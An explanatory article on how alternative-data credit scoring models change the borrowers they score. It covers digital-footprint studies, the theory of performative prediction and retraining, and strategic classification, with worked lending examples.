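# Performative prediction and feedback loops in alternative-data lending

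## How phone and platform data become credit scores, and how scores change borrowers

Alternative-data lenders decide who gets a loan, and on what terms, using information other than a formal credit record, such as phone use, payments, online shopping or social contacts. They feed this information into a statistical model that predicts who will repay. Lenders act on the predictions and borrowers respond, so the next batch of data partly reflects the earlier use of the model. Computer scientists call a prediction performative when acting on it changes the outcomes or data it concerns. In lending, this feedback can make a model worse or make a mistaken model look right.

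The loans are mostly small. The World Bank describes personal digital credit as instant, automated, remote and unsecured, with terms as short as a week. Mobile-money providers, which let people store and send money by phone, are among the main lenders. In 2024, 44% of them offered a credit product, and the number of customers borrowing from them rose by half between September 2023 and June 2024, according to *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit* (2026), a report by GSMA, the phone operators' trade body. In Kenya, 32% of adults borrow from mobile-money providers, according to a World Bank survey cited in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026), a study of credit scoring in Nairobi.

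### How a lender decides a small online loan

After an applicant installs a lending app and accepts its terms, the app collects data from the phone. TechCabal (2025), an African technology publication, lists text-message alerts, contacts, app usage, device details and location. Some lenders also ask for a bank verification number or access to bank statements. A representative of one app-based lender told the Kenyan outlet Business Today that the company looks at over 10,000 factors, including how people list their contacts. This lender relies largely on data from the device for new customers because it has no history with them. It later adds their behaviour in the app and their repayment record.

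Lenders can do little with raw records until they turn them into numbers that describe a person. Björkegren and Grissen (2017) describe one method in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*. They count each subscriber's calls, texts and movements by hour, contact and place, then summarise the counts by average, spread, trend over time and regularity. This produces about 5,500 summaries, which they call indicators. They chose indicators with some intuitive link to repayment. For instance, phone use that repeats on a monthly cycle may point to a salary.

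The model turns the indicators into an estimated probability of default. Default means failure to repay, but lenders define it differently. The South American phone company that Björkegren and Grissen studied counted a bill as in default at 15 days overdue. A German online furniture shop did so only when it passed the bill to a collection agency, after three unanswered reminders and about three and a half months after the order.

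A common form of model is logistic regression, which fits a weight to each indicator using past loans whose outcome the lender knows:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the probability of default, the x's are the applicant's indicators, and a and the b's are the fitted numbers. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, fitted such a model to orders at the furniture shop, which ships goods before collecting payment. A customer might arrive through a paid advert and order in the evening from a Windows computer, using a Gmx email address that does not contain the customer's name. The published weights put this customer's chance of default at about 0.7%. If the customer mistypes the email address, the estimate rises to 3.7%. It rises to 9.9% if the order also comes from an Android phone, and to 19.5% if it is also placed after midnight.

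The lender then sets a cut-off, the estimated risk above which it refuses credit. The shop set its cut-off at 10%, based on its gross margin, because it loses money on average on customers whose chance of default exceeds that margin. With the weights above, the hour of the order alone would determine whether the Android customer was above or below the cut-off. This example is simplified, since the shop's real estimate also used a credit bureau's score.

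The shop offered everyone the same prices and decided only whether a customer could pay by invoice. Loan apps usually also use the data to set the credit limit, interest rate and repayment schedule, TechCabal reports, and the same customer may get different rates for the same amount at different times. Other lenders publish one price. M-Shwari, a Kenyan mobile-money loan, costs 7.5% for 30 days, according to a review of the evidence on VoxEU. That is roughly 90% a year before compounding.

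A first loan is usually tiny. Borrowers who repay on time get a higher limit and may borrow again, an arrangement that lenders call a loan ladder. The lender also uses repayment records to retrain the model from time to time, fitting it again on loans made while the previous version was in use. Retraining is meant to improve the model. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael (2022) studied Upstart, an American platform that scores people partly on education and job history. They found that its later loans earned markedly higher returns than its earlier ones, which they read as consistent with further training of the model. A change in the economy or in the mix of applicants might produce the same pattern, and Carmichael works for Upstart.

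### Why lenders believed in the data

Lenders compare scoring models using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid as safer than a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Berg and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.6 is desirable where information is scarce and 0.7 or more is the goal where it is plentiful. The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks borrowers, so if every borrower became twice as likely to default, the AUC could barely change while the lender lost a great deal of money.

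Berg and colleagues had records of 270,399 purchases at the furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. For each purchase they had ten variables that any website can observe, including the device type, operating system, email provider, hour, and whether the customer typed in lower case. They called these variables the digital footprint. For about 255,000 purchases they also had a conventional credit bureau score. The bureau score alone reached an AUC of 68.3% and the footprint alone 69.6%. Together they reached 73.6%, because the two are only weakly correlated (around 10%). The footprint also worked for customers too new to credit to have a bureau score, with an AUC of 72.2%, or 68.4% when they tested the model on customers whose data they had not used to fit it.

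The shop also saved money after it began using the footprint on 19 October 2015. In a group made up mainly of larger orders, for which it already consulted the bureau score, the default rate fell from 3.62% in the six weeks before to 2.33% in the six weeks after. The share of customers offered an invoice rose slightly, from 39.0% to 40.1%. There was no control group, because the shop switched all customers on the same day. However, the authors found no similar drop in defaults around the same date a year later, when no rule had changed.

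Björkegren and Grissen studied poorer borrowers with thinner credit records. The phone company in their study wanted to move prepaid customers to plans with a monthly bill, in effect a revolving credit line of about $30. It did not yet know who would pay, so it accepted people with a wide range of credit histories, including none. This makes the data valuable, because most lenders see repayment only from the people they approved, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Of the 7,068 subscribers who took up the offer, 11% defaulted. Credit bureau records barely distinguished defaulters from the rest (AUC between 0.51 and 0.57), while standard models using phone indicators reached 0.71 to 0.77.

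Those figures come from testing on borrowers of the same period. When Björkegren and Grissen fitted their models on earlier customers and tested them on later ones, the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.63 for one standard model and from 0.76 to 0.60 for the other. More cautious versions, which compared only people who had joined in the same week, had lower AUCs to begin with but declined less. The test was rough because it used a single later period and half as much phone data per person, so part of the fall may come from having less data. Still, nobody was scoring these subscribers on their calls, so they had no reason to change how they used their phones. A scoring model can lose accuracy without feedback, so a falling AUC is weak evidence that borrowers have reacted to the score.

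Neither study could observe such a reaction. The phone data came from before the credit offer, and the researchers did the scoring afterwards. The German shop was already using the footprint, but according to the paper, people at that time usually left such traces without a further thought. The researchers did look for gaming. A model they fitted on purchases from October 2015 to February 2016 reached an AUC of 69.2% on purchases from August to December 2016, almost the same as before. That is reassuring about one shop over that period, but it is little evidence of how customers behave once they know what counts.

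Berg and colleagues cited the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique that a relationship in past data may fail once a policy depends on it, because people adjust to the policy. They wrote that the digital footprint might become "the digital equivalent of the expensive suit" that people once wore to the bank. Their results show that the footprint is vulnerable to such changes. The variables that cost money to change, such as owning an expensive device or paying for email, reach an AUC of 61.0% alone. Those that cost nothing to change, such as the hour or the use of capital letters, reach 67.4%, partly because there are more of them.

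The working-paper version of *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) took the argument further. It argued that if bad payers can imitate good ones without spending money or effort, everyone's footprint will look alike and become uninformative. If imitation takes enough money or effort that only good payers bother, the lender may learn even more from the footprint than before. The outcome therefore depends on how much money or effort imitation takes, which neither founding study measured.

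### Four ways in which a score changes what it measures

Degradation means that a model in use becomes worse at predicting who will repay. Entrenchment means that a model's predictions persist because acting on them makes them come true or stops the lender from gathering evidence against them. Four separate mechanisms push lending models toward degradation or entrenchment.

**Borrowers alter the data.** Gaming is changing the data that a model uses without changing one's likelihood of repaying. A customer who learns to use capital letters and order before midnight looks safer but is as risky as before. Gaming tends to degrade the model's predictions, since the indicator loses its connection with repayment. If a customer stops clicking on adverts and so buys less on impulse, both the data and the person have changed, and the model remains right. As a defence, Björkegren and Grissen recommend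 indicators that are expensive to fake, such as spending or travel. Security research on lending, including *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), covers applicants who alter their inputs to win a better decision and attackers who want to damage the lender's model.

**Loan terms alter repayment.** *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes in its classification of feedback loops the case of a lender that rates a person as high-risk and grants the loan at a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and if the borrower defaults, the lender records a correct prediction, although the same person might have repaid on cheaper terms. Good scores can also confirm themselves, because a borrower who expects a larger loan next month has a reason to repay the current one. Both effects tend to entrench the original scores, and retraining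 does not help, because the new data match the old model's predictions. A lender that responds to risk with a very small limit can instead make default less likely, because a small loan is easy to repay. Researchers in Malawi, writing on VoxEU, found that customers knew little about their loan terms and regularly paid late, so some of the apparent risk in the records may be confusion.

**Refusals remove evidence.** Before October 2015, the furniture shop ran an experiment on most orders between €100 and €1,100 and let nearly everyone pay by invoice, so it could see who defaulted, whatever their traits. Afterwards it offered invoices to about 90% of these customers and could not find out whether any of the rest would have paid. This is a simple case of entrenchment, because a lender that wrongly refuses someone never sees the repayment that would correct its mistake. Di Maggio and colleagues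 estimate that a conventional model would have rejected 60% of the borrowers with credit scores below 640 whom Upstart funded. A lender using that model would not have learned whether they repaid.

Refusals also distort the lender's measure of its own accuracy. Berg and colleagues point out that a score is likely to separate good payers from bad ones less sharply in a group the lender has already filtered than in the whole population, because the most obvious risks are gone. A lender's AUC may therefore fall after it begins to use a score, even if borrowers' behavior does not change.

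**Borrowers react to being watched and pursued.** They may change how they borrow and whether they repay after learning that an app has copied their contacts, or after a lender shames them in public. Mwesigwa and colleagues report that Kenyan lenders have faced accusations of public shaming, privacy violations and annual rates above 100%, and that borrowers have responded by changing SIM cards and by refinancing one digital loan with another. Loan stacking is borrowing from several lenders at once, often to repay one with money from another. It makes repayment data misleading, because the repaid loan is recorded as a success and may raise the borrower's limit while their total debt grows. This is hard for any single lender to detect.

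Strategic default means choosing not to repay a loan one could repay. Small online loans invite it because the lender holds so little as security. The phone company in Björkegren and Grissen's study could cut off a defaulter's number, but the defaulter could open a new prepaid account. Borrowers who dislike the lender and expect no larger loan from it may be better off defaulting than repaying. A model fitted on customers less prone to strategic default will miss this, so such reactions tend mainly to make its predictions worse. The default rate on Kenyan digital loans has reached 40%, which Mwesigwa and colleagues attribute to borrowers changing SIM cards and refinancing, but the figure alone is not enough to distinguish the effect of these tactics from that of the loans' price or borrowers' lack of money. Lenders in Kenya have responded with more scoring and new sources of data about borrowers.

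## What theory says about retraining on borrowers the model has changed

Lenders usually retrain a scoring model when it loses accuracy. But if the old version changed the borrowers, the new one will change them again. Retraining might never end, or it might settle on a model that fits the data only because that model helped produce them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this problem its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*, which first appeared in 2020. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) date the field's beginning to that paper in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

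### The distribution map, the stable model and the optimum

Ordinary machine learning assumes the population stays the same whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for the model's parameters, such as the weights in a logistic regression. The distribution map D(θ) gives the population the lender will face once it uses model θ, including borrowers' indicators and whether they repay. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong model θ is about borrower z.

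The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the borrowers that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because changing the model changes both the predictions and the people. The performative optimum θₒ is the model with the lowest performative risk:

θₒ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

A performatively stable model θₛ is the best fit to the data that its own use produces:

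θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ)

In the last formula the population stays fixed while the lender searches for the best θ. This is how retraining works in practice, since a lender fits each new model to data gathered under the old one:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A stable model is therefore one that retraining leaves unchanged. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a lender can check for stability by refitting one model on its own data, but to check that a model is optimal, the lender would have to know how borrowers would respond to every other model.

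### A worked loan example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the predicted score. The same arithmetic can describe a loan, here with invented numbers. Half of all applicants look risky (X = +1) and half look safe (X = −1). An applicant's probability of default is

0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX

and the model predicts 0.5 + θX. The term 0.2X is the risk that applicants bring with them. The term 0.2θX is the effect of the score, for instance because a bad score leads to a higher interest rate. With no score (θ = 0), 70% of risky-looking applicants and 30% of safe-looking ones default.

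Suppose the lender measures loss by the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The best fit then matches the default rates in the latest data, so each round of retraining gives θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.2θₜ. Starting from 0, the lender gets 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and later values approach 0.25.

| Model in use | Predicted default, risky-looking | Actual default, risky-looking | Expected squared error |
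|---|---|---|---|
| No score (θ = 0) | 50% | 70% | 0.25 |
| First fit (θ = 0.2) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum (θ = 1/3) | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The first model was right about unscored borrowers, but it understates the risk by four points once the lender starts using it. Retraining corrects this mild degradation. The stable model's predictions are exactly right, so they will pass any check against actual defaults. But risky-looking applicants now default five points more often than they would with no score, and safe-looking ones five points less often. The overall default rate is still 50%, so the lender's total losses don't reveal the change.

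The lender's accuracy also looks better than before. Ranking applicants by X gives an AUC of 0.70 when the score has no effect on borrowers and 0.75 at the stable model. The lowest possible expected squared error for unscored borrowers is 0.21, even if their true default rates are known, but the stable model reaches 0.1875. That gain comes entirely from borrowers becoming more predictable.

The optimum goes further in the same direction. It predicts the wrong default rate for both groups, such as 83% when 77% default. It still has the lowest error because overstating the risk pushes the groups' default rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when probabilities are closer to 0 or 1. A lender that searched for the model with the lowest error on its own data would exaggerate risk and cause some of the defaults it predicted. Researchers call a firm's ability to steer people through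 its predictions performative power.

A bad score can also lower the risk of default. If it leads to a very small loan that is easier to repay, the last term might be −0.2θX. Retraining then gives θ values of 0.2, 0.16 and 0.168, and settles at one sixth. Risky-looking applicants default 67% of the time, less than with no score, but the expected squared error is 0.222, worse than the 0.21 possible for unscored borrowers. The optimum here predicts that 64% of risky-looking applicants will default, when 67% do. Understating the risk weakens the protective effect, which keeps the groups easier to tell apart.

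In their review of 84 works, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call loops of the first kind self-fulfilling and loops of the second kind self-negating. In both versions of the loan example, the performative optimum makes the two groups more different than the stable model does. Prediction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a lender's scoring is good for its borrowers.

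### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever model the lender starts from, if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity of the borrowers, ε, limits how far the population can move when the model changes by a given amount. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the least total change needed to turn one set of records into the other. The smoothness of the loss, β, limits how much a change in one borrower's record can alter that borrower's influence on the parameters. The third quantity, γ, measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values. If γ is small, many different models fit almost equally well, and a slight change in the data can move the best fit a long way.

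The proof compares any two models. If they are a distance r apart, the borrower populations they produce differ by at most εr, which changes the gradient of the expected loss by at most βεr. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most (εβ/γ)r. When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings any two models closer together, and the Banach fixed-point theorem implies that repeated retraining converges to the same stable model from any starting point. Convergence is linear, meaning that the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In the loan example, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is 0.2, so the distance to the stable model falls by a factor of five per round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

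A lender has some control over two of these quantities. It can raise γ by penalizing large weights when it fits the model. Perdomo and colleagues do this in their credit-scoring simulation because logistic regression alone does not guarantee the required curvature. It can lower ε by making the loan depend less on the score. Charging everyone the same price, as M-Shwari does, removes one way a score can change repayment, though the score can still affect it through refusals and credit limits.

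Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In one of the paper's examples, put in lending terms, a lender predicts a single default probability θ for the whole market. If θ is below one half, the lender makes large loans and everyone defaults. If θ is one half or above, it keeps loans small and everyone repays. Retraining after a prediction of 0 therefore gives 1, and retraining after a prediction of 1 gives 0, so the models alternate forever. Each model fits the previous borrowers perfectly but is completely wrong about the borrowers it produces. The market has an optimum at one half but no stable model. Retraining fails because the population changes abruptly at one half, so no finite ε bounds its response.

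Retraining can fail to settle even when borrowers respond only weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is linear in θ, so the best fit always lies at one end of the permitted range, and each refit moves the model to the opposite end however weakly borrowers respond. They also construct cases in which ε equals or exceeds γ/β and retraining never settles, so relaxing the bound ε < γ/β would require other assumptions. This is a worst-case bound, and in their credit simulation retraining also settled at some response strengths above it.

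The paper also shows that the distance between the stable model and the optimum is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that a borrower's loss can change per unit of change in that borrower's data. If borrowers respond weakly, a lender that keeps retraining therefore ends up with close to the lowest error it could achieve. This is useful because the optimum is hard to find directly. Even with a well-behaved loss and weak feedback, the performative risk may not be convex, so methods that reduce error step by step can miss the optimum. But the result concerns only the lender's error, and both models in the loan example make risky-looking applicants default more often.

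### Separating a borrower's own risk from the effect of the score

At the stable model in the loan example, 75% of risky-looking applicants default as predicted, and the final data contain no sign that only 70% would have done so without the score. The earlier versions of the model do contain one. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses cases in which

average outcome = s + b × prediction

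where s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model and b is the strength of the feedback. Each retrained prediction then equals s plus b times the previous one, so successive changes shrink or grow by the factor b. In the loan example the first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.24. The second change (0.04) divided by the first (0.2) gives b = 0.2, and it follows that s = 0.2, which is the original 70%. After two rounds of retraining the lender could jump straight to the stable model. It could also work out how much of the risk its own scoring had created.

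Hardt notes that this calculation works only if s and b stay the same between rounds. Suppose an economic slowdown raises s from 0.2 to 0.22 before the second round. The third model is then 0.26, the ratio of the changes is 0.3, and the lender overestimates the feedback by half. The lender can't tell from the sequence of models alone whether the feedback is stronger or s has changed.

Feedback can also differ between people. Hardt shows that the stable prediction for a person is then s/(1 − b), using that person's own values. Suppose two applicants would each default 70% of the time with no score. The first has savings, so a higher rate affects them little (b = 0.2), while the second is affected much more (b = 0.5). The stable model predicts 75% for the first and 90% for the second, and both predictions come true. The lender will treat the second as a much worse risk, although the two are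 equally risky when the score has no effect on their loans. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predicting default at a given interest rate could remove this kind of feedback, but the lender needs to have seen similar people at different rates.

Hardt's main theorem concerns strong feedback, where b is above 1 and plain retraining diverges. A large enough penalty on the size of predictions makes retraining converge, and when b is the same for everyone, the resulting model ranks people correctly by the part of their outcome that does not depend on the model. But with a penalty of λ, outcomes end up 1 + λ times as large as predicted, so a lender's model can stop changing and still be badly calibrated.

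Varying decisions on purpose is a more direct way to find feedback. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) uses interventions to test whether predictions change outcomes. It also cites earlier work finding that a model produces more false positives when people rely on it too heavily and it later trains on cases it made predictions about. In lending, this would mean wrongly marking more people as future defaulters.

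### Borrowers who remember and a world that moves

Perdomo and colleagues assume that borrowers respond to the current model as if no earlier one had existed. Someone who took an expensive loan last month, however, begins this month with less money. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, d′ = Tr(d; θ), in which the new population d′ depends both on the model and on the previous population d. Their condition for retraining to settle is stricter:

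ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

When β equals γ, as in the loan example, the permitted sensitivity falls from 1 to one half. One of the paper's examples shows why. The outcome is 1 plus ε times the last outcome plus ε times the current prediction. Retraining sets the prediction equal to the last outcome, so the last outcome counts twice. With ε = 0.6, a population without memory settles at 2.5. With memory, outcomes starting from 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing.

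People also differ in how quickly they learn about a change. If half the borrowers in the loan example respond one round late, the models are 0.2, 0.22, 0.242 and 0.246, and they still settle at 0.25. Hardt's calculation on the first three models would give a feedback strength of 0.1, half the true value. A lender that measures feedback soon after a change may therefore underestimate its strength.

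Brown and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with three groups of loan applicants, each a copy of the same 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. One group responded to each new model at once, and the others responded one and two rounds late. Except at the strongest response they tried, accuracy reached a high level long before the model stopped changing, so good accuracy is weak evidence that a model has become stable. At a moderate response, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. Waiting for everyone to catch up before retraining reduced the gap only to 2.09%. The gap later disappeared, but by then the slower applicants had already missed out on favourable predictions. The size of these effects depends on how the researchers assumed applicants would behave, so the simulation shows how such a gap could arise but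 doesn't measure a real one.

Borrowers also change for reasons unrelated to the score. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of the population follows outside forces and the rest responds to the model:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ

Here Pₜ is the outside component at time t, which might reflect a harvest or a change in the law. The outside share dilutes the feedback, so the condition for retraining relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)β). But the stable model now moves as Pₜ moves. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining on the latest data tracks it well when the drift is slow and poorly when it is fast and unpredictable. A lender's model could therefore keep going out of date even if feedback is mild.

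### Learning from a limited number of loans

The main theorems assume that the lender sees its whole population, whereas real lenders work from samples. Perdomo and colleagues give a version for samples, but when each record has many variables, its error shrinks very slowly as data is added. Halving the error takes about 2ᵐ times as much data when a record has m variables, or 1,024 times as much for ten. Björkegren and Grissen used far more than ten, with about 5,500 phone indicators.

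In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a much faster convergence rate under stronger assumptions about how smoothly the population responds. For a fixed number of rounds, halving the error takes only about four times as much data. They also show that a chance error in one round affects later ones. If the lender overestimates a weight, the inflated weight changes who borrows next, and part of the error carries over into the next fit.

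They test this on a simulated lending market in which higher rates drive off safer borrowers. Each applicant has a risk score between 0 and 1. As the lender's single parameter rises, a growing share of applicants comes from a group with mostly high scores, but the chance of default at any given score stays the same. In 10,000 runs, a nominal 95% confidence interval from a single fit contained the stable value 82% of the time with mild feedback and 4% with strong feedback. Repeated retraining under strong feedback raised coverage to 92% with an interval that ignored inherited errors, and to 97% with the corrected method. A lender that fits a model once and reports a narrow margin of error may thus have a precise estimate for a population that will have changed by the time the model is in use.

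The feedback in this market depends on the lender using a crude model. Hardt proves that a change in the mix of applicants does not alter a least-squares fit if the model can take any shape and some applicants of every kind remain. The simulated lender's one-parameter curve cannot match the true relation between score and default, so it shifts whenever the mix shifts. Real markets may be harder to deal with because the safer people within each score band may leave. The default rate at that score would then change too, and fitting a more flexible model to the same data would not prevent it.

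Lenders often try a model on a few customers before using it on everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such a trial can reveal when the people in it react to the predictions. In the worst case, the trial group fulfils the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the trial makes the model look more accurate than it is. The paper's guarantees also weaken as the predictions change the data of a larger share of people, so the more a lender influences its trial customers, the less it can safely conclude about others.

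The researchers illustrate the result with records of 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Job centres use risk predictions to assign training. The researchers counted 1,816 people whose records changed within 14 days. Even with so few changes, they could guarantee only that the model's error on the wider population would be at most 0.3 above its training error, on a scale where guessing 50% for everyone scores 0.69. Nearly all of the 0.3 came from the changed records. The records did not include past predictions, so the exercise illustrates the formula but does not measure a real effect.

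Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model fitted before any feedback has the tightest guarantee, and they recommend using later rounds to estimate how many people respond. Retraining can still reduce error, because the guarantee covers the worst possible response. In the loan example, where the response is mild and regular, retraining lowers the expected squared error from 0.194 to 0.1875.

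The margins lenders put around individual predictions need similar care. Conformal prediction uses past errors to give each prediction a range that should contain the true outcome, say, 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies this method to a public credit dataset with simulated manipulation by borrowers. As manipulation grew, ranges based on old data contained the true outcome well below 90% of the time. Retraining the model and then setting the ranges on fresh data came much closer to the target, but the ranges were wider.

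### How well the assumptions fit online lending

The basic theory assumes that a single institution's model shapes the population, but borrowers who stack loans respond to several models at once. Suppose four lenders share the borrowers in the loan example and each adds 0.3θX to the probability of default, using its own θ. If one lender retrains while the others keep their models fixed, its model will settle, because 0.3 is below 1. If all four retrain together, the combined feedback is 1.2, which is above 1, and their scores move apart until they predict certain default for risky-looking applicants and certain repayment for the rest. Each lender could measure its own influence correctly and still conclude that it was harmless. Brown and colleagues point to later work by Narang and others on populations that react to several competing institutions.

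Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same population. This assumption fails when borrowers learn how an app works or fall into debt, because they then respond differently to the same model. The theory also assumes that borrowers respond to the model's exact parameters, which lenders keep secret. The secrecy matters little when the score affects borrowers through the interest rate, since they can struggle with the payments without knowing the model. It matters more when borrowers try to game the score, because they can react only to what they have guessed or heard.

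The theory assumes that a lender retrains only after borrowers have adjusted to the current model and the lender knows who repaid. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a lender may wait years to observe defaults. The wait is shorter for digital loans, some of which last only a week, so their lenders could in principle retrain many times a year. But shorter loans do not help people learn any faster what an app rewards. A lender that retrains monthly may therefore be fitting each model to borrowers who are still reacting to the model two versions earlier.

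The distribution map covers all applicants, but real lenders see repayment only from those they approve. Fybish and Susnjak list this problem, called selective labels, as a separate kind of feedback loop. Hardt's results depend on every kind of applicant remaining in the data, and a lender that refuses an entire group breaks that condition. In the loan example, a lender that refused everyone with X = +1 would still get an estimate of their risk, because the formula assumes that the two groups mirror each other. If that assumption were wrong, the lender would have no loans to that group that could reveal the error.

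Brown and colleagues acknowledge that institutions have no clear way to verify that a fixed response exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They treat their theorems as showing that retraining is a sensible policy if the population does not react too strongly. Experiments have done little to test that condition. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset that records how a population responds to a series of different models, partly because collecting one could be expensive or unethical. Researchers usually take a fixed dataset, such as a public file of credit records, and add a response of their own design.

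## What theory says about borrowers who alter their data

The distribution map describes how borrowers' data change with the model, but not why. Strategic classification offers an explanation for gaming. In this theory, the lender announces a rule, and borrowers then decide whether changing their data is worth the effort or expense.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory its standard form. It opens with the example of a school that knows children from homes with many books do better. If the school starts counting books when it admits pupils, parents can buy books that nobody reads, and the count loses its value as a predictor. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once people aim for it.

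### The lender moves first

The lender publishes a rule f, which gives each record a value of +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). A borrower with record x then chooses the record y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. The lender wants its decision to match the one that the borrower's original record deserved. Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so a borrower facing refusal changes the record only if the cheapest acceptable one costs less than 2.

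Suppose that people who naturally make more than six calls a day repay, that nobody else does, and that borrowers will make up to two extra calls a day to get a loan. If the lender accepts everyone with more than six calls, anyone who naturally makes more than four will add enough calls to get in. If the lender instead requires more than eight, only people who naturally make more than six will qualify, and every decision will be right. This is a strategy-robust rule, which allows for how people will change their behaviour in response. As Perdomo and colleagues point out, the best such rule is also the performative optimum.

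This accuracy makes approval harder for good borrowers, a burden the lender's error rate does not measure. Someone who naturally makes seven calls needed no extra ones under the first rule but must add more than one under the second. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) shows that stricter cut-offs designed to resist gaming benefit the institution but leave the people it classifies worse off.

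With many kinds of data, the best rule may be very hard to find. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for separable costs, which depend only on how far one number describing the new record exceeds one number describing the old. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so a fast method is unlikely to exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers rules that are only locally best. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are restrictive, because between any two records at least one direction of change must be free. If one applicant calls a lot and travels little while another does the reverse, at least one of them could copy the other at no cost.

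Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. The approach beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was only roughly right and there was little gaming. The researchers simulated the spammers' responses from assumed costs, so the test provides little evidence of how real people react.

### Why unequal costs do the damage

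Many lenders use a score to set the size and price of a loan, so a borrower may gain from every extra point. Suppose the score adds w points for each unit of some behaviour, and changing the behaviour from x to x′ costs (c/2)(x′ − x)². One more unit gains the borrower w and costs c(x′ − x), so the borrower stops where the two are equal:

x′ = x + w/c

When a score uses several behaviours, a borrower shifts each one by its weight divided by the cost of changing it, provided that changing one does not affect the cost of changing another. If all borrowers have the same costs, they all shift each behaviour by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same and the lender can subtract the shift.

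Problems start when altering data costs some borrowers more than others. Ana naturally makes 6 calls a day and Ben makes 5, and the lender correctly considers Ana the safer borrower. Ana's cost is 1 and Ben's is 0.25, perhaps because Ben has a cheaper calling plan.

| Weight on calls | Ana's calls | Ben's calls | Who looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | Ana |
| 0.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | Ana |
| 1/3 | 6.33 | 6.33 | Neither |
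| 1 | 7 | 9 | Ben |

The order holds only when 6 + w is greater than 5 + 4w, so the weight w must be below 1/3. At a weight of 1, a lender that refitted its model on these two people would conclude that more calls mean more risk.

The stricter cut-off also fails if some people can add calls more cheaply than others. If one group could add calls at half the price, a cut-off of eight would admit everyone in that group who naturally makes more than four, so no single cut-off would suit both groups.

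### Giving manipulable data less weight

Economists call the same problem muddled information. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) distinguish a person's natural action, what they would do if nobody were scoring them, from their gaming ability, which plays the role of 1/c above. An observer who sees nine calls cannot tell whether natural action or gaming ability produced them. Their earlier work proved that raising the stakes makes the data less informative about the natural action. A phone record might therefore be a better guide for a $10 loan than for a $500 one.

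They then ask how much weight someone who knows this should give the data. Suppose the lender wants its score to match the natural action, gaming ability is unrelated to it, and both have a variance of 1. The score is then w times the natural action plus w² times gaming ability, and after the lender subtracts the average shift, its expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴

The first term is the loss from understating real differences between people, and the second is the loss from rewarding gaming. Frankel and Kartik split the same total differently, into the loss from information that gaming has destroyed and the loss from poor use of the information that remains.

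| Rule | Weight | Information lost | Poor use of the rest | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best fit to unscored people | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Performatively stable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Performative optimum | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

Once in use, the model that best fits unscored people does no better than a model that ignores the data. Repeated retraining moves the weight on the data from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and it eventually settles at 0.68. But if the standard deviation of gaming ability were three times that of the natural action, the weight would end up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13.

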